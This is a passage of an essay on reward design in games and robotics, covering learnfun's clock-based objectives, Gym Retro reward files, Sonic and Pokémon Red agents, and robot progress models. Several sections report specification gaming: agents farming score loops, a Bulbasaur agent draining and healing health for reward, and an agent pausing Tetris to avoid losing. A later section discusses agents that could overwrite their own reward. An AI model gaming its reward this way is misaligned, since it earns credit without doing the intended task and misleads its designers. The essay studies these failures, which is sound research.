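Accepting more kinds of change lets more unrelated bytes qualify by chance, especially when the samples are few and widely spaced. At the widest spacing, learnfun takes about four memories from the Mario recording, and an unrelated byte has a one in 24 chance of rising throughout them. Accepting steady falls too doubles that to one in 12, and adding signed comparisons in both directions brings it to nearly one in six. In The Karate Kid, the widest spacing gives only two memories, so every byte that differs between them would qualify.

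### Replaying the game with different inputs

None of these changes removes the free-running counters, which rewarded playfun for waiting. An intervention test could find them by saving the emulator's state at some point in the recording and replaying the next stretch several times with different inputs. The emulator is deterministic, so any difference between replays must come from the inputs. If a byte changes but goes through the same values in every replay, the inputs did not affect it during that stretch, and learnfun could ignore it.

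This example covers 600 frames of Tetris, about 10 seconds, with made-up starting values and results. The table shows the score and the line count each as a single number and includes only the values at the end of each replay, but the test would compare every frame.

| Value | At the start | Press nothing | Tap Down often | Press Start once | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frame counter, high byte | 12 | 15 | 15 | 15 | Discard |
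| Frame counter, low byte | 200 | 32 | 32 | 32 | Discard |
| Count of pieces | 20 | 21 | 27 | 20 | Keep |
| Score | 140 | 140 | 190 | 140 | Keep |
| Completed lines | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | Undecided |

The line count ends the same in every replay because no replay completes a line. If the test discarded every byte that ends the same, it would discard the line count, Mario's world number and other values that seldom change. It should therefore discard only those that also change during the replays.

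Without the frame counter, pausing and losing would score the same, as in the earlier example. Playfun could still press pause by chance, but it would no longer choose to pause every time. The test would also remove much of the credit that once made "press no buttons" take over all of playfun's futures.

The test can show that the player affects a number, but not that raising the number is good. The count of pieces passes because tapping Down brings in more pieces and pausing stops them. But each piece adds 1 wherever it lands, so playfun would keep dropping pieces quickly and badly.

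The choice of inputs also matters. A timer that stops only during a pause would look like a clock to a tester who never pressed Start. If the tester did press Start, the timer would pass, and playfun's objective would slightly favor not pausing.

Nobody appears to have tried this test on learnfun's objectives, but researchers have built similar tests into software that maps NES games. The software needs to know whether the player is in control, because many games take control away while moving between rooms. *Automatic Mapping of NES Games with Mappy* (2017) describes a version that tries each button except Start and compares the screenshot three frames later with one from the recorded play. If any screenshot differs, the player has control.

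*MappyLand* (Osborn, Summerville and colleagues, 2021) runs only two alternatives, for 17 frames each. In the first, the player holds up and right and occasionally presses one of the other buttons. In the second, the player holds down and left and uses the other button. If the background and the moving objects are the same in both, the program concludes that the player has no control. Both versions of the test look for moments when the player has no influence, whereas learnfun would need to find bytes that the player never influences.

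Learnfun could also use the mapping check in its original form to identify the transitions between levels and leave those frames out. Timers in those frames probably produced the ordering that Murphy printed for Super Mario Bros.

Neither test would add much computing time to learnfun. The check accounts for nearly all of the extra computing in Osborn and colleagues' program, because the program repeats it every seven frames while somebody plays. Learnfun would need to run its test only once per recording. Replaying all 4,000 frames of the Mario demonstration with 20 sets of inputs would take about 40 seconds at Murphy's speed, much less time than playfun needs to choose a few seconds of play.

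### Changing the memory itself

Hobbyists find a character's position by hand in a similar way. In *Character's x,y,z Coordinates*, a thread on a forum for people who make computer-assisted recordings, an emulator programmer recommends standing still and keeping the memory values that stay the same, then moving and keeping the values that change. The last step is to watch the remaining candidates while walking around.

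Murphy's later paper, *The glEnd() of Zelda* (SIGBOVIK 2016), finds the player's position by changing memory and observing the effect. This can distinguish bytes that an input test would confuse. A game may keep a character's position in one byte and copy it to another for drawing, so both change as the character walks. Changing the original moves the character, but changing the copy has no lasting effect if the game overwrites it every frame.

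For learnfun, this would help identify what a byte does, but someone would still have to decide whether a higher value was better. Mario's position is a good objective because his levels run to the right. The position of a falling Tetris piece can be just as easy to find, but moving the piece to the right is not progress.

### A penalty for losing

Another approach is to make playfun penalize losing directly, by subtracting a large amount from the score of any trial that reaches the end of the game. Somebody would first have to find out how each game records that it is over. In Tetris, playfun could check the byte that stores the current phase of play.

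Other games mark the end of a game in their own ways. In Contra, according to Data Crystal, one byte changes from 0 to 1 when the first player's game is over. The next byte does the same for the second player, but it is also 1 when there is no second player, so a penalty attached to it would apply throughout a one-player game. The number of lives is not a safe substitute because, for the second player at least, it is 0 both during the last life and after the game is over.

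A penalty for losing would not have prevented the Tetris pause. Playfun ignores negative results when it scores a move, so a lost trial scoring −2 and one scoring −102 both count as 0. In the earlier example, pausing would still score 38 and playing on would still score 2. In a position where losing had scored above zero, the penalty would make pausing more likely. The penalty would also affect which futures playfun keeps, because the scores for futures do include losses. But the loss would not appear in any future until it was less than about 13 seconds away.

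Playfun could also count losses when it scores moves, but it would then avoid jumps Mario could make safely, as in the earlier pit example.

In the other games, a penalty for game over would mostly apply too late. Bub became careful on his last life without one. To stop him wasting his earlier lives, somebody would have to find where the game stores the number of lives in memory and penalize each decrease. This might also keep Pac-Man away from the ghosts near the end of the level, but it would not help him find the last 13 dots.

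### A recording of failure

Murphy thought that a recording of a player dying "would help for lots of other reasons" besides setting the length of playfun's futures, but he didn't list them. One possible reason is that a system could compare success with failure and discard whatever looks the same in both. Some newer systems try to do this by training on failed attempts.

If Murphy had also recorded a Tetris game in which he stacked pieces at random and lost without completing a line, the frame counter and the count of pieces would have risen in both recordings, but the line count would have risen only in the good one. Comparing the recordings could therefore remove the count of pieces, which the intervention test would keep. Learnfun would have to compare individual bytes before building its orderings, because an ordering that began with the line count would probably still include a clock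 as a tie-breaker.

This change could remove useful objectives. In Super Mario Bros., a player who runs into a pit has usually been moving right until then, so Mario's horizontal position would increase in both recordings. If learnfun discarded that position, it would lose one of its best objectives for the game. A gentler method could treat only the last few seconds before a death as bad, but somebody would have to choose how many.

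Even if the line count were the only objective in Tetris, playfun's random futures would rarely complete a line, so almost every move would score 0.

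## Do objectives that people write from game memory fail in the same way?

A person who knew what the bytes in Tetris meant could write an objective that counted completed lines and ignored the clock. Researchers have set up more than a thousand games in roughly this way. A designer finds out what the useful addresses hold, picks a few, and writes a rule that turns changes in their values into a reward. This removes the clocks that distorted learnfun's objectives, and it lets the designer reward decreases in a value and recognise a lost game. But programs trained on such rewards still find ways to collect them without getting further in the game.

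### What a designer can put right

OpenAI's Gym Retro software turns games for older consoles into tasks for reinforcement learning. OpenAI announced the full version, with more than 1,000 games, in *Gym Retro* (2018). The program that learns to play is called an agent, and each of its attempts is an episode.

For every game in Gym Retro, somebody supplies a saved state to start from, a list of useful memory addresses, and a file that defines the reward and the end of an episode. The instructions, *Game Integration*, use a Sega game called Airstriker as an example. Its list gives the addresses of the score, the number of lives and a game-over flag. The agent gets one unit of reward for each point scored, and the episode ends when the flag is 1 and no lives are left.

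To find the score, a person plays the game and searches the memory for a value that changes as the score on the screen does. The two may not match exactly, because some games leave out the final zeros or store each digit separately. With separate digits, a change from 199 to 200 raises the hundreds digit by 1 and lowers the other two by 9 each. With weights of 100, 10 and 1, the changes add up to 100 − 90 − 9 = 1. A rule that ignored the falls would add 100 points instead of 1.

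Most of Murphy's failures have a direct remedy in this system:

| Failure in Murphy's programs | What a designer can do |
|---|---|
| Frame counters pass for progress | Leave them out of the reward |
| Lowering an opponent's health earns nothing | Attach a reward to the fall |
| Losing matters only through side effects in memory | End the episode when the game-over value appears |
| Presses of Start get from the menus into play | Begin from a saved state and disallow Start |
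| Random play seldom reaches a distant goal | Add rewards for smaller steps towards it |

Gym Retro bans the Start button by default, which Murphy didn't want to do. Whether a Tetris agent needs that ban depends partly on its reward. An agent rewarded only for completed lines would gain nothing by pausing, but a penalty for losing or a reward for every step survived would give it a reason to pause. Gym Retro lets designers add a survival reward in a single line, and a designer who did so would be putting the clock back into the objective by hand.

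The trouble usually starts with the last row of the table. According to the instructions, the ideal reward would be one point for beating the game, since nothing else could earn it. But an agent that never beats the game would get no reward to learn from. Designers therefore reward something easier, often the score. The instructions include a warning that in some games a player can score without limit by standing still and hitting the same enemy each time it reappears.

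OpenAI found similar behavior in many agents and called it reward farming. In Cheese Cat-Astrophe and Blades of Vengeance, the characters moved in endless loops because this earned points quickly. The designers had found the right memory address for the score, and the agents really were scoring. Score was a much better guide in Gradius, where shooting any enemy earns points and staying alive mostly takes quick reactions.

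### Moving right in Sonic the Hedgehog

The test in *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018), built on three Sonic games, instead bases its reward on Sonic's horizontal position. An agent earns nothing by standing still, and has earned 9,000 × p when it has covered a fraction p of the distance to the end of a level. Finishing adds a bonus of up to 1,000, which shrinks steadily to zero over an episode's five-minute limit.

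Position suited these levels partly because the researchers chose levels that fit it. They left out stretches that were incompatible with the reward and ended levels before the boss fights.

Moving right was still sometimes the wrong thing to do. In one underwater level, Labyrinth Zone Act 2, the player has to turn round and go left for a while, and an average player needs 20 to 30 seconds to get back to where the detour began to pay. All that time, the agent's total reward is lower than if it had stopped at the turning. Learnfun has the same difficulty when Mario steps back. Nichol and colleagues changed the training reward so that it paid only when Sonic got further right than he had been before in that episode:

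reward = max(0, current position − furthest earlier position).

The agent then loses no reward for going back and gains none for covering the same ground again, so it can't collect extra reward by running to and fro. The change improved the scores considerably, but the reward still doesn't indicate when to turn round. One policy trained on 47 levels at once, including this one, had a final score of 1,338 on it, compared with 9,871 on the first level of Sonic 2. The detour is a likely reason for the lower score, though other obstacles may have contributed.

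On 11 levels kept back for testing, the best of the trained agents averaged 3,128, while people averaged 7,438 after two hours of practice on other levels and up to an hour on each test level. A short script called JERK scored 1,904, beating PPO, a standard learning algorithm, when PPO had no prior training. Like playfun, JERK has no policy and doesn't use the picture. It runs right with occasional jumps, backs up if the reward stops rising, and replays its best sequences of inputs more and more often. The test delays some inputs at random to discourage memorised solutions, so JERK can't rely completely on these replays.

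One trained agent did find a bug that let it slip through the walls of a Sonic level to move right. OpenAI's *Retro Contest* (2018) presents this as an example of odd behaviour caused by a particular reward. Someone trying to finish the level quickly would probably welcome the bug, so whether it is a failure depends on what the designer wanted, as with the bug that let Mario bounce off an enemy above him.

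OpenAI then ran a public contest on Sonic levels it had made. The best entry scored 4,692 out of a theoretical maximum of 10,000, according to OpenAI's *Retro Contest: Results* (2018). *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced Procgen, a set of games that generate new levels as needed, partly because agents had struggled to generalise from Sonic's few levels and progress was hard to measure. The repository for the original software, OpenAI's *Gym Retro*, became read-only on 29 May 2026. A successor, stable-retro, gained support for newer versions of Python in January 2025, according to the Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2025).

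### Four rewards for Pokémon Red

Pokémon Red is a harder case because no single number tracks progress through it. In this 1996 Game Boy game, the player explores a large world, catches creatures called Pokémon, and trains them in turn-based battles. The story takes many hours, and advancing it often requires talking to the right person or using the right item.

Peter Whidden trained an agent on it and described the results in *Training AI to Play Pokemon with Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a video watched by millions. The agent beat the game's first gym leader but could not find its way through a cave called Mt. Moon, and it kept buying Magikarp, a notoriously weak fish (GamesRadar, *AI spends 7,000 hours beating Pokemon Red's first gym*). Pleines, Addis and colleagues, including Whidden, then measured the effect of each part of a similar reward in *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning*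 (2025).

Their agent sees a shrunken picture of the screen, a small map of where it has been, and a few values such as its creatures' health and levels. It presses one of seven buttons every 24 frames. An episode starts with a budget of 10,240 presses, a little over an hour of play, and each event completed adds another 2,048. The reward has four parts, and computing it requires values from the Game Boy's memory:

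| Part | What the agent receives | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 2 for each trainer beaten or step in the story | Following the story |
| Navigation | 0.005 for each new place visited in the episode | Exploring |
| Healing | 2.5 × the fraction of health restored, summed over the party | Using potions and Pokémon Centers |
| Levels | 0.5 per level up to a total of 22, then 0.125 per level | Building a team without endless training |

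The last part is 0.5 × min(S, 22 + (S − 22)/4), where S is the sum of the party's levels. The researchers set the threshold at 22 because they considered that a reasonable total for facing the second gym leader.

They trained agents with different parts of the reward removed or changed, five times each, and compared them with 30 games by skilled people. The agents usually began with Squirtle, a water creature well suited to beating Brock, the first gym leader. This table gives some of the averages:

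| Player | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Visits to Pokémon Centers | Heals | Places visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100% | 100% | 12.5 | 23 | 1,997 |
| Full reward | 99% | 85% | 19.1 | 12.8 | 4,275 |
| No level reward | 95% | 79% | 20.3 | 11.7 | 4,560 |
| No healing reward | 99% | 91% | 0.04 | 1.5 | 5,637 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 4% | 0% | 0 | 0.02 | 3,284 |
| No navigation reward | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 35 |
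| Full reward, starting with Bulbasaur | 95% | 0% | 88.2 | 399.3 | 2,283 |
| No healing reward, starting with Bulbasaur | 97% | 26% | 0.01 | 8.7 | 4,787 |

With the full reward, the agent reached Cerulean City, where the second gym is, in 85 per cent of episodes, although it needed more than twice as many button presses as a person. It beat the second gym leader in only 27 per cent of episodes. Results varied a lot between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

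### Getting hurt in order to heal

Agents that started with Bulbasaur, a plant creature, never reached Cerulean City because they stayed in Mt. Moon, collecting healing rewards by fighting wild bats called Zubat. Bulbasaur and Zubat each have a move that drains health from the opponent, so the two could pass health back and forth almost indefinitely. The agent received a reward each time Bulbasaur recovered health. Before Bulbasaur fainted, the agent took it to a Pokémon Center and collected a larger healing reward.

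The loophole exists because the rule rewards health gained but doesn't penalize health lost, which is the same mistake as counting only the rising digits of a score. Suppose a creature loses half its health and then recovers it. If the reward followed every change in health, the agent would receive −1.25 and then +1.25, for a total of zero. The actual rule ignores the loss and gives +1.25 for the recovery, and the agent can repeat the cycle indefinitely.

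A rule that penalized losses would close the loophole, but it would also penalize the agent for every blow it took in battle, and the agent might learn to avoid fights it needs to win.

This is a clearer case of specification gaming than the Tetris pause, because the farming did earn more reward. Bulbasaur agents trained without the healing reward completed more events and visited more places, which would have earned them about 25 more points under the full reward. The farmers made up for that with about 390 extra heals. If heals were worth the same on average in both groups, farming earned more overall as long as each heal restored at least about 3 per cent of one creature's health. The level rewards should have been similar, since the two groups' parties were about the same size and strength.

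Some of the other agents also farmed the healing reward, by fighting wild creatures near the starting town and going home to the player's mother, who heals the party for free. Deleting that reward stopped all the farming, but agents then almost never went to a Pokémon Center, so when their whole party fainted, the game sent them back to the start instead of to a nearby town. Agents with Squirtle still reached Cerulean City, but they beat its gym leader in 7 per cent of episodes, down from 27 per cent.

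### Ten times the reward for exploring

Without the navigation reward, the agent hardly left its starting area. Multiplying the reward by ten made it do almost nothing but explore, and it avoided battles and menus, which use up button presses. It rarely got past Brock.

The agent did badly by its own reward as well as at the game, so it was not successfully exploiting the reward at the game's expense. It visited 3,284 places, fewer than the ordinary agent's 4,275. At 0.05 points a place and 2 an event, its exploration and events earned about 197 points per episode, while the ordinary agent's behaviour would have earned about 317 on the same scale. Even an agent that aimed only to visit new places should have fought more, because beating Brock opens new areas and completing events lengthens the episode.

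The likely reason is that these benefits arrive late. The training method discounts future rewards by 0.3 per cent for each button press of delay, which gives an effective horizon of about 333 presses, or a little over two minutes of play. That is ten times as long as playfun's longest future, and rewards beyond it lose value gradually instead of being ignored, but beating Brock takes thousands of presses. As in Tetris, looking only a short way ahead let the program ruin its later chances of doing well on its own objective.

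The discount had a stranger effect when the agent could choose its first creature. It always picked Charmander, a fire creature that is weak against Brock's rock Pokémon. Pleines and colleagues explain that reaching Squirtle takes one more button press and Bulbasaur two, so Charmander brings the reward for choosing slightly sooner. Most agents take more than 3,000 presses to beat Brock, and a reward 3,000 presses away counts for about one eight-thousandth of its value at the moment of choosing, so saving a single press was enough to decide the choice.

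### Did storing a creature teach the agent to stay away?

Part of the reward for Whidden's Pokémon agent depended on the total level of its party. Players can store creatures they don't need in the computer at a Pokémon Center, and when the agent pressed enough buttons to store one, the total dropped sharply and the agent received a large negative signal. HyScaler's *AI Excels at Learning Pokémon Red in 50,000 Hours* quotes Whidden as saying that after one such loss, "the AI will avoid it entirely in all future games".

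The story comes from Whidden himself, whose video has a chapter on it called "PC Trauma". The press reports appear to follow the video, so they add no independent evidence. The mechanism is plausible, though. The sum of the levels in the party is a reasonable measure of a team's strength as long as the team only grows, but it leaves out creatures in storage. Under the 2025 formula, for example, a party with levels 12 and 6 has a value of 9, and storing the weaker creature reduces this to 6. If that drop were subtracted from the agent's reward, the agent would lose as much as it gained from visiting 600 new places.

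Reinforcement learning could also make the effect last. After a large loss, training makes the preceding actions less likely, including walking into the building. Once the agent stops going in, it no longer makes the many harmless visits that would correct the impression.

The 2025 results are a reason for caution about this explanation. Agents without a healing reward also stayed away from Pokémon Centers, averaging 0.04 visits or fewer. They had little to gain from going in, which could explain their avoidance without supposing that each had lost a creature there. Agents with a healing reward visited often, and removing the level reward barely changed how often. So a bad experience may have started the avoidance in Whidden's agent, and the lack of a healing reward may have sustained it. Separating the two effects would require running his original version with and without the penalty.

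One fix would be to use the rule from Sonic and give a reward only when the sum of the levels exceeds its previous maximum. Ignoring decreases in the sum would be worse, because the agent could store a creature and take it out again to be rewarded for the same levels repeatedly.

The level reward also had an unexpected effect on how many creatures agents collected. They ended up with an average of 3.5 with the reward and 1.6 without it, but their strongest creature was at about level 27 either way. Catching a creature adds all of its levels to the sum at once, so collecting weak ones is an easy way to raise the total, which may also explain the Magikarp.

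### What remained of Murphy's failures

The reward still did not penalize blackouts, in which the whole party faints. Agents using the full reward had about nine per episode, compared with about two for people. Agents also still failed to reach distant goals. To get to the third gym, a player has to find an item, teach a creature to cut down trees, and use that skill through the menus on one particular tree. No agent managed this, because nothing earlier in the game had required any of these steps. Pleines and colleagues think another reward could encourage these steps, but that each added reward risks creating new loopholes.

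Pausing, however, no longer helped the agent. Start was one of the seven buttons, because players need it to use items, and opening the menu stops the action much as a pause does. But sitting in the menu earns no reward and uses up the budget of button presses. Agents can still get stuck in menus without being rewarded for it. Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) say in *PokeRL* that agents in Pokémon Red often degenerate into repeating actions, spamming menus or wandering. They added several mechanisms against loops and spam to a system that trains agents only on the opening tasks, up to the first battle with a rival. Some of this behaviour may come from poor learning, which a better reward wouldn't necessarily fix.

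### Marking an AI model by the state of the game

More recent projects also use a game's internal state to mark AI models that can look at a screen and choose actions. For Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *GameWorld*, this is a way to avoid the errors that creep in when software reads the score from a picture or another AI model judges the play. They set 170 tasks in 34 browser games and added code to each game that reports values such as the score, the level or the number of coins. Their evaluator computes

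progress = (best score − starting score) / (target score − starting score),

limited to the range from 0 to 1, and a task counts as a success when the model reaches the target. Here "score" means whichever value, or sum of values, the task uses.

A model gets 100 actions per task. The game pauses while the model chooses each one, so slow models are not at a disadvantage.

In Tetris, models that choose from a list of named actions can wait, move or rotate a piece, drop it slowly or at once, or hold it for later, but the list has no pause action. Models that use the keyboard directly have keys for the same moves and one for starting or retrying. The evaluator also removes the main reason to pause, because a loss only resets the game and the model continues with its remaining actions. It keeps its best progress towards the target whether it then loses or stalls.

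Whether waiting could raise the total depends on what the task counts. The number of pieces landed or seconds survived would rise without any input, but the number of completed lines rarely would, since pieces that fall untouched pile up in the same columns.

Such free progress is more likely in running games, because the character moves forward without any input until it hits something. All 18 combinations of model and controls averaged between 49 and 56 per cent progress in these games, compared with 26 to 56 per cent in puzzle games. The narrow range would make sense if part of the distance required little skill. Testing a player that only waited would show how much of the distance that was, but the main results compare the models only with each other and with two people.

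Across all the games, the best model tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, averaged 42 per cent progress and completed 21 per cent of the tasks. A person new to the games averaged 64 per cent progress and completed 55 per cent of the tasks. The two measures can differ widely for the same play. In one case, a model collecting resources in a copy of Minecraft reached 90 per cent progress but never finished.

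GameWorld's measure is also under less optimization pressure than the rewards in Pokémon, because the models receive instructions in words and the test does not train them to raise the number. If someone trained a model on this measure, the choice of value for each task would matter much more.

Other recent benchmarks score play in different ways. Ouyang and colleagues class LMGame-Bench, BALROG and Orak, which each cover between 6 and 12 games, as having verifiable evaluation. They say that VideoGame-Bench relies on rougher heuristics and that GameVerse uses AI models that interpret images to estimate progress.

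### Raising a number and overwriting it

All these agents raised their numbers by playing, even when the play was pointless. Bulbasaur did recover its health, and Sonic did end up further to the right. Even the Tetris bug that credits a new player with the demonstration's lines works through the ordinary buttons. None of the agents wrote a new value straight into memory, as people do when they add a game to Gym Retro and want to check that they have found the right address.

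An agent could do the same only if it could access the memory other than through the controller. Playfun could choose only button presses. GameWorld's models control a game inside a browser that also stores the values that determine their marks, so the limits on their actions matter more. The software rejects any key, click or command that a game's rules don't allow.

A poorly chosen reward and a reward that the program can overwrite need different remedies. A better choice of reward would have stopped Bulbasaur's battles with the bats, but it wouldn't stop a program that could overwrite its reward. Restricting access would prevent the overwriting, but the program would still get just as much reward for fighting the bats.

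## Can newer systems that learn progress from demonstrations tell it from elapsed time?

A robot folding a towel has no score in memory, so rewarding its progress requires judging that progress from camera images. Nobody can do that by hand for every frame of every attempt. Many robotics researchers therefore start, as Murphy did, with recordings of someone doing the task well. In a successful demonstration, later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones, so researchers can use the order of the frames to train a progress model, which estimates how far the task has advanced. That estimate then serves as a reward.

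Most of these models still confuse progress with time to some extent. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 models that score robot videos. Some of the videos included a setback or ended before the task was complete. On most of those, nearly two thirds of the models gave scores that tracked elapsed time more closely than progress on the task.

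### The same assumption, with pictures

Progress models share learnfun's main assumption, that whatever rises during a good demonstration is worth raising. But their input is images instead of bytes, and no single pixel measures success, so training adjusts a neural network until its output rises over the demonstrations. They also usually learn from many recordings instead of one, and researchers usually use their output to train a policy instead of to guide a search.

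A common training target is t/T, the current frame number divided by the number of frames in the recording. In a demonstration of 100 frames, the target is 0.25 at frame 25 and 1 at the end. Learnfun's value fraction gives almost the same numbers for any ordering that rises on every frame, such as a two-byte frame counter. So a counter fits this target as well as anything could, and a network that could read the frame number would not need to learn anything about towels.

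Camera images seldom show a frame number, which is an advantage over game memory. But the network may still be able to infer it in other ways, and recent models include measures meant to prevent that.

### Playing part of the video backwards

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *ReWiND*, trained a model on the frames of a video so far and a written instruction, such as "close the door". If the video matches the instruction, training reduces the sum

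Σ (R(first t frames, instruction) − t/T)²,

where R is the model's output. If the video shows some other task, the target is 0 throughout.

Targets only rise in successful demonstrations, so Zhang and colleagues create falling ones by rewinding videos. They cut a video at a random frame and add some of the preceding frames in reverse order, so a robot that has just grasped a cup seems to let go of it. In a video of 10 frames, they might keep frames 1 to 6 and then add frames 5, 4 and 3. The targets rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and then fall to 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. A model that only counted frames would predict 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 for the last three.

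Zhang and colleagues also hide the frame numbers from their model, which is a transformer, a kind of neural network. Designers usually give a transformer a code for each input's position in the sequence. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the model could "cheat" by reading progress from these codes, so they attach a code only to the first frame. This may not completely hide the video's length, because the marked frame makes up a smaller share of a longer video, but rewinding makes length a poor guide to progress.

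The training data came from 20 simulated tasks in Meta-World, a set of exercises for a robot arm, with five demonstrations each, and from about 356,000 recordings in Open-X, a public collection of robot data. The researchers trained policies on eight new Meta-World tasks. After 100,000 steps, the policies' average success rate, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, was 79 per cent, compared with about 40 per cent for policies trained with the best competing reward model. On a real two-armed robot, an hour of training raised average success over five tasks from 12 to 68 per cent, compared with a rise from 8 to 10 per cent with the competing model.

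These policies also received a bonus when a task was actually complete. In the real-robot experiments, a person signalled completion. The success rates therefore don't show how well the policies would have done with the progress scores alone.

Zhang and colleagues also ran ablations, in which researchers remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. The table gives two rank correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none:

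| Version of the reward model | Scores against time, in new successful demonstrations | Ranking of failed, nearly successful and successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Without rewinding | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Position code on every frame | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| No demonstrations from the test environment | 0.77 | 0.18 |

Position codes on every frame improved the scores' agreement with time but worsened the ranking of failed and successful attempts. A model that relied partly on a clock would show the same pattern, since a clock matches time perfectly but can't distinguish a failed attempt from a successful one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model with these codes learned to predict rising rewards whatever the video showed. Rewinding improved the ranking more than anything else in the table except demonstrations from the test environment. These ablations compare only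 the models' scores and don't test how often robots trained on those scores succeed.

### Measuring the distance between two frames

Another approach is to compare two frames directly. Rank2Reward (2024) learned to predict which of two frames came later. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, also predict how far apart they are. For frames u and v of a demonstration with T frames, the target is

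d(u, v) = (v − u) / (T − 1).

In a demonstration of 101 frames, the distance from frame 20 to frame 50 is 0.3, and from frame 50 to frame 20 it is −0.3. While a policy learns, its reward at each step is the predicted distance from the current frame to the next one. These frames are close together, so the predictor's training favours short gaps, choosing a gap of Δ frames with probability proportional to 1/Δ.

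Training on both orders of each frame pair should help with hesitation. When the person in a demonstration stands still, two frames can look identical. The model then sees the same pair of pictures with a target of +d in one order and −d in the other, so its best prediction is their average, 0. If training used only forward pairs, the target would always be positive, and the model would learn to reward standing still. This follows from the training target, but Liu and colleagues did not test it separately.

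They did test a version without the reversed pairs, and it could predict only forward progress. Success dropped sharply on two Meta-World tasks, putting a basketball in a basket and pushing a kettle with a stick. Failed grasps are common in both, and this version counted them as partial progress.

With reversed pairs, TimeRewarder beat all the competing learned rewards, including Rank2Reward, on nine of ten Meta-World tasks. It also beat Meta-World's handwritten rewards on nine. Each task had 100 demonstrations and 200,000 steps of practice, and the success rate was nearly perfect on nine tasks.

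As with ReWiND, the policies also received a reward for real success. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment without that reward and reported no successes in 200,000 frames, although the agent completed part of the task. They report this just after introducing an extra baseline, so it may apply only to that baseline. It is unclear how much TimeRewarder achieves on these tasks by itself.

Single frames also cause trouble when a robot has to go back and forth. Liu and colleagues give the example of a hand that reaches for a drawer and later passes through the same position on its way out. The two frames look the same, but the first is four steps from the goal and the second is only one, so the model can do no better than predict the average of 2.5 steps for both. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the model a short history of frames.

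### A clock that runs backwards too

Reversing a video makes the number of frames a poor guide to progress, but it doesn't remove a clock visible in the picture. Suppose every demonstration has the same length and shows a stopwatch. When the video runs backwards, the stopwatch reading and the target both fall. A network could therefore fit the rewound videos and the reversed pairs perfectly by reading the stopwatch and ignoring the robot. ReWiND's mismatched videos would only train it to detect whether the video matched the task. Learnfun's frame counters would also still track the target, since rewinding a recording of the game's memory would rewind the counters.

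Few robot videos show a clock, but other things in them change in step with the task. If the arm always pulls back after finishing, for instance, a model could learn to reward pulling back. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019) described the general problem for programs that copy a person's actions. In its best-known example, a program learns to drive from recordings in which a dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking so well that the program can learn to brake when the light is on and ignore the road. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) examined the same problem in learned rewards.

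Reversed videos also look different from most real failures. Liang and colleagues point out that a robot drops an object forwards in time. In a rewound video, a cup travels smoothly back to its place on the table, whereas a dropped cup falls and may roll away. Rewinding also can't produce a video of the robot carefully putting the cup on the wrong plate.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three reward models, including a ReWiND model they trained on Open-X, with human judgments of real robot attempts. When people preferred one of two attempts, the models matched their choice 72 to 77 per cent of the time for picking up and placing objects, but only 52 to 62 per cent of the time for using tools. Guessing would match 50 per cent of the time. In one video, the scores from ReWiND and one of the other models kept rising while a robot pouring nuts towards a plate spilled some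 outside it.

The result for ReWiND may understate how well the method works, because training it on Open-X alone resembles the last ablation in the table above, in which the score for ranking attempts fell from 0.82 to 0.18. Tian and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is a shortage of recorded failures, because researchers often discard them. When they added videos of real failures to one model's prompt, its rankings agreed more closely with people's.

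Recordings of failed attempts can help a system tell progress from elapsed time, and might have done so for learnfun. T-REX (2019), an early example, learned rewards for Atari games from demonstrations ranked from worse to better play. *Robometer* (2026) extends such comparisons to robots in general. Liang and colleagues report that it estimates progress, success and which of two attempts is better, and that its data include more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, some of them failed or poor attempts.

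### A clock gets the best score

Researchers often check a progress model with value-order correlation, which measures how closely the model's scores follow elapsed time in successful videos. Liang and colleagues included a baseline that ignored the video and returned the elapsed time. It necessarily scored a perfect 1.000, higher than all the real models.

Their own test uses 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks. Learned policies controlled the robots, so the failures occurred naturally. Annotators marked when each part of a task was achieved and when it was lost, so the score can fall as well as rise. The table shows selected results. The first two models are general-purpose models from Anthropic and OpenAI, which were asked to score a whole sequence of frames. The others are specialised for scoring robot behaviour.

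| Model | Value-order correlation | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time only | 1.000 | 0% | None reported |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 24% | 70% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 24% | 74% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.915 | 47% | 17% |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 26% | 18% |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 4% | 21% |
| TOPReward | 0.379 | 50% | 11% |

The general-purpose models missed about three quarters of the falls but were usually right when they reported one. The specialised models that detected more falls also raised many false alarms. Only about one change in ten was a fall, so a model that always predicted a rise would beat half of the specialised models on an average that counts rises and falls equally. That average covers only models given a single camera view.

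Detection also depended on the kind of setback. In one recording, a robot knocked over the shelf while putting books back. Of the nine models whose scores Liang and colleagues plotted, five lowered their scores when the shelf fell, while two ended with higher scores than before. Robometer, which caught only 26 per cent of setbacks overall, detected more than half of those in which the robot lost something it had achieved. Putting an object in the wrong place was harder to detect because it looks like progress unless the model checks the destination against the instruction. Each of the specialised models caught at most half of these errors.

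The best models did better at comparing finished attempts. When several attempts at the same task had ended differently, these models gave the highest final score to the most complete one in at least three quarters of cases, while guessing would do so in fewer than half. A model can therefore be useful for choosing between finished attempts even if its scores within each one track elapsed time. RoboReward, for example, detected almost no falls but was among the best at picking out completed attempts.

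This test did not include ReWiND or TimeRewarder, so it can't show whether their training on reversed video would have improved the results.

### When robots train on the score

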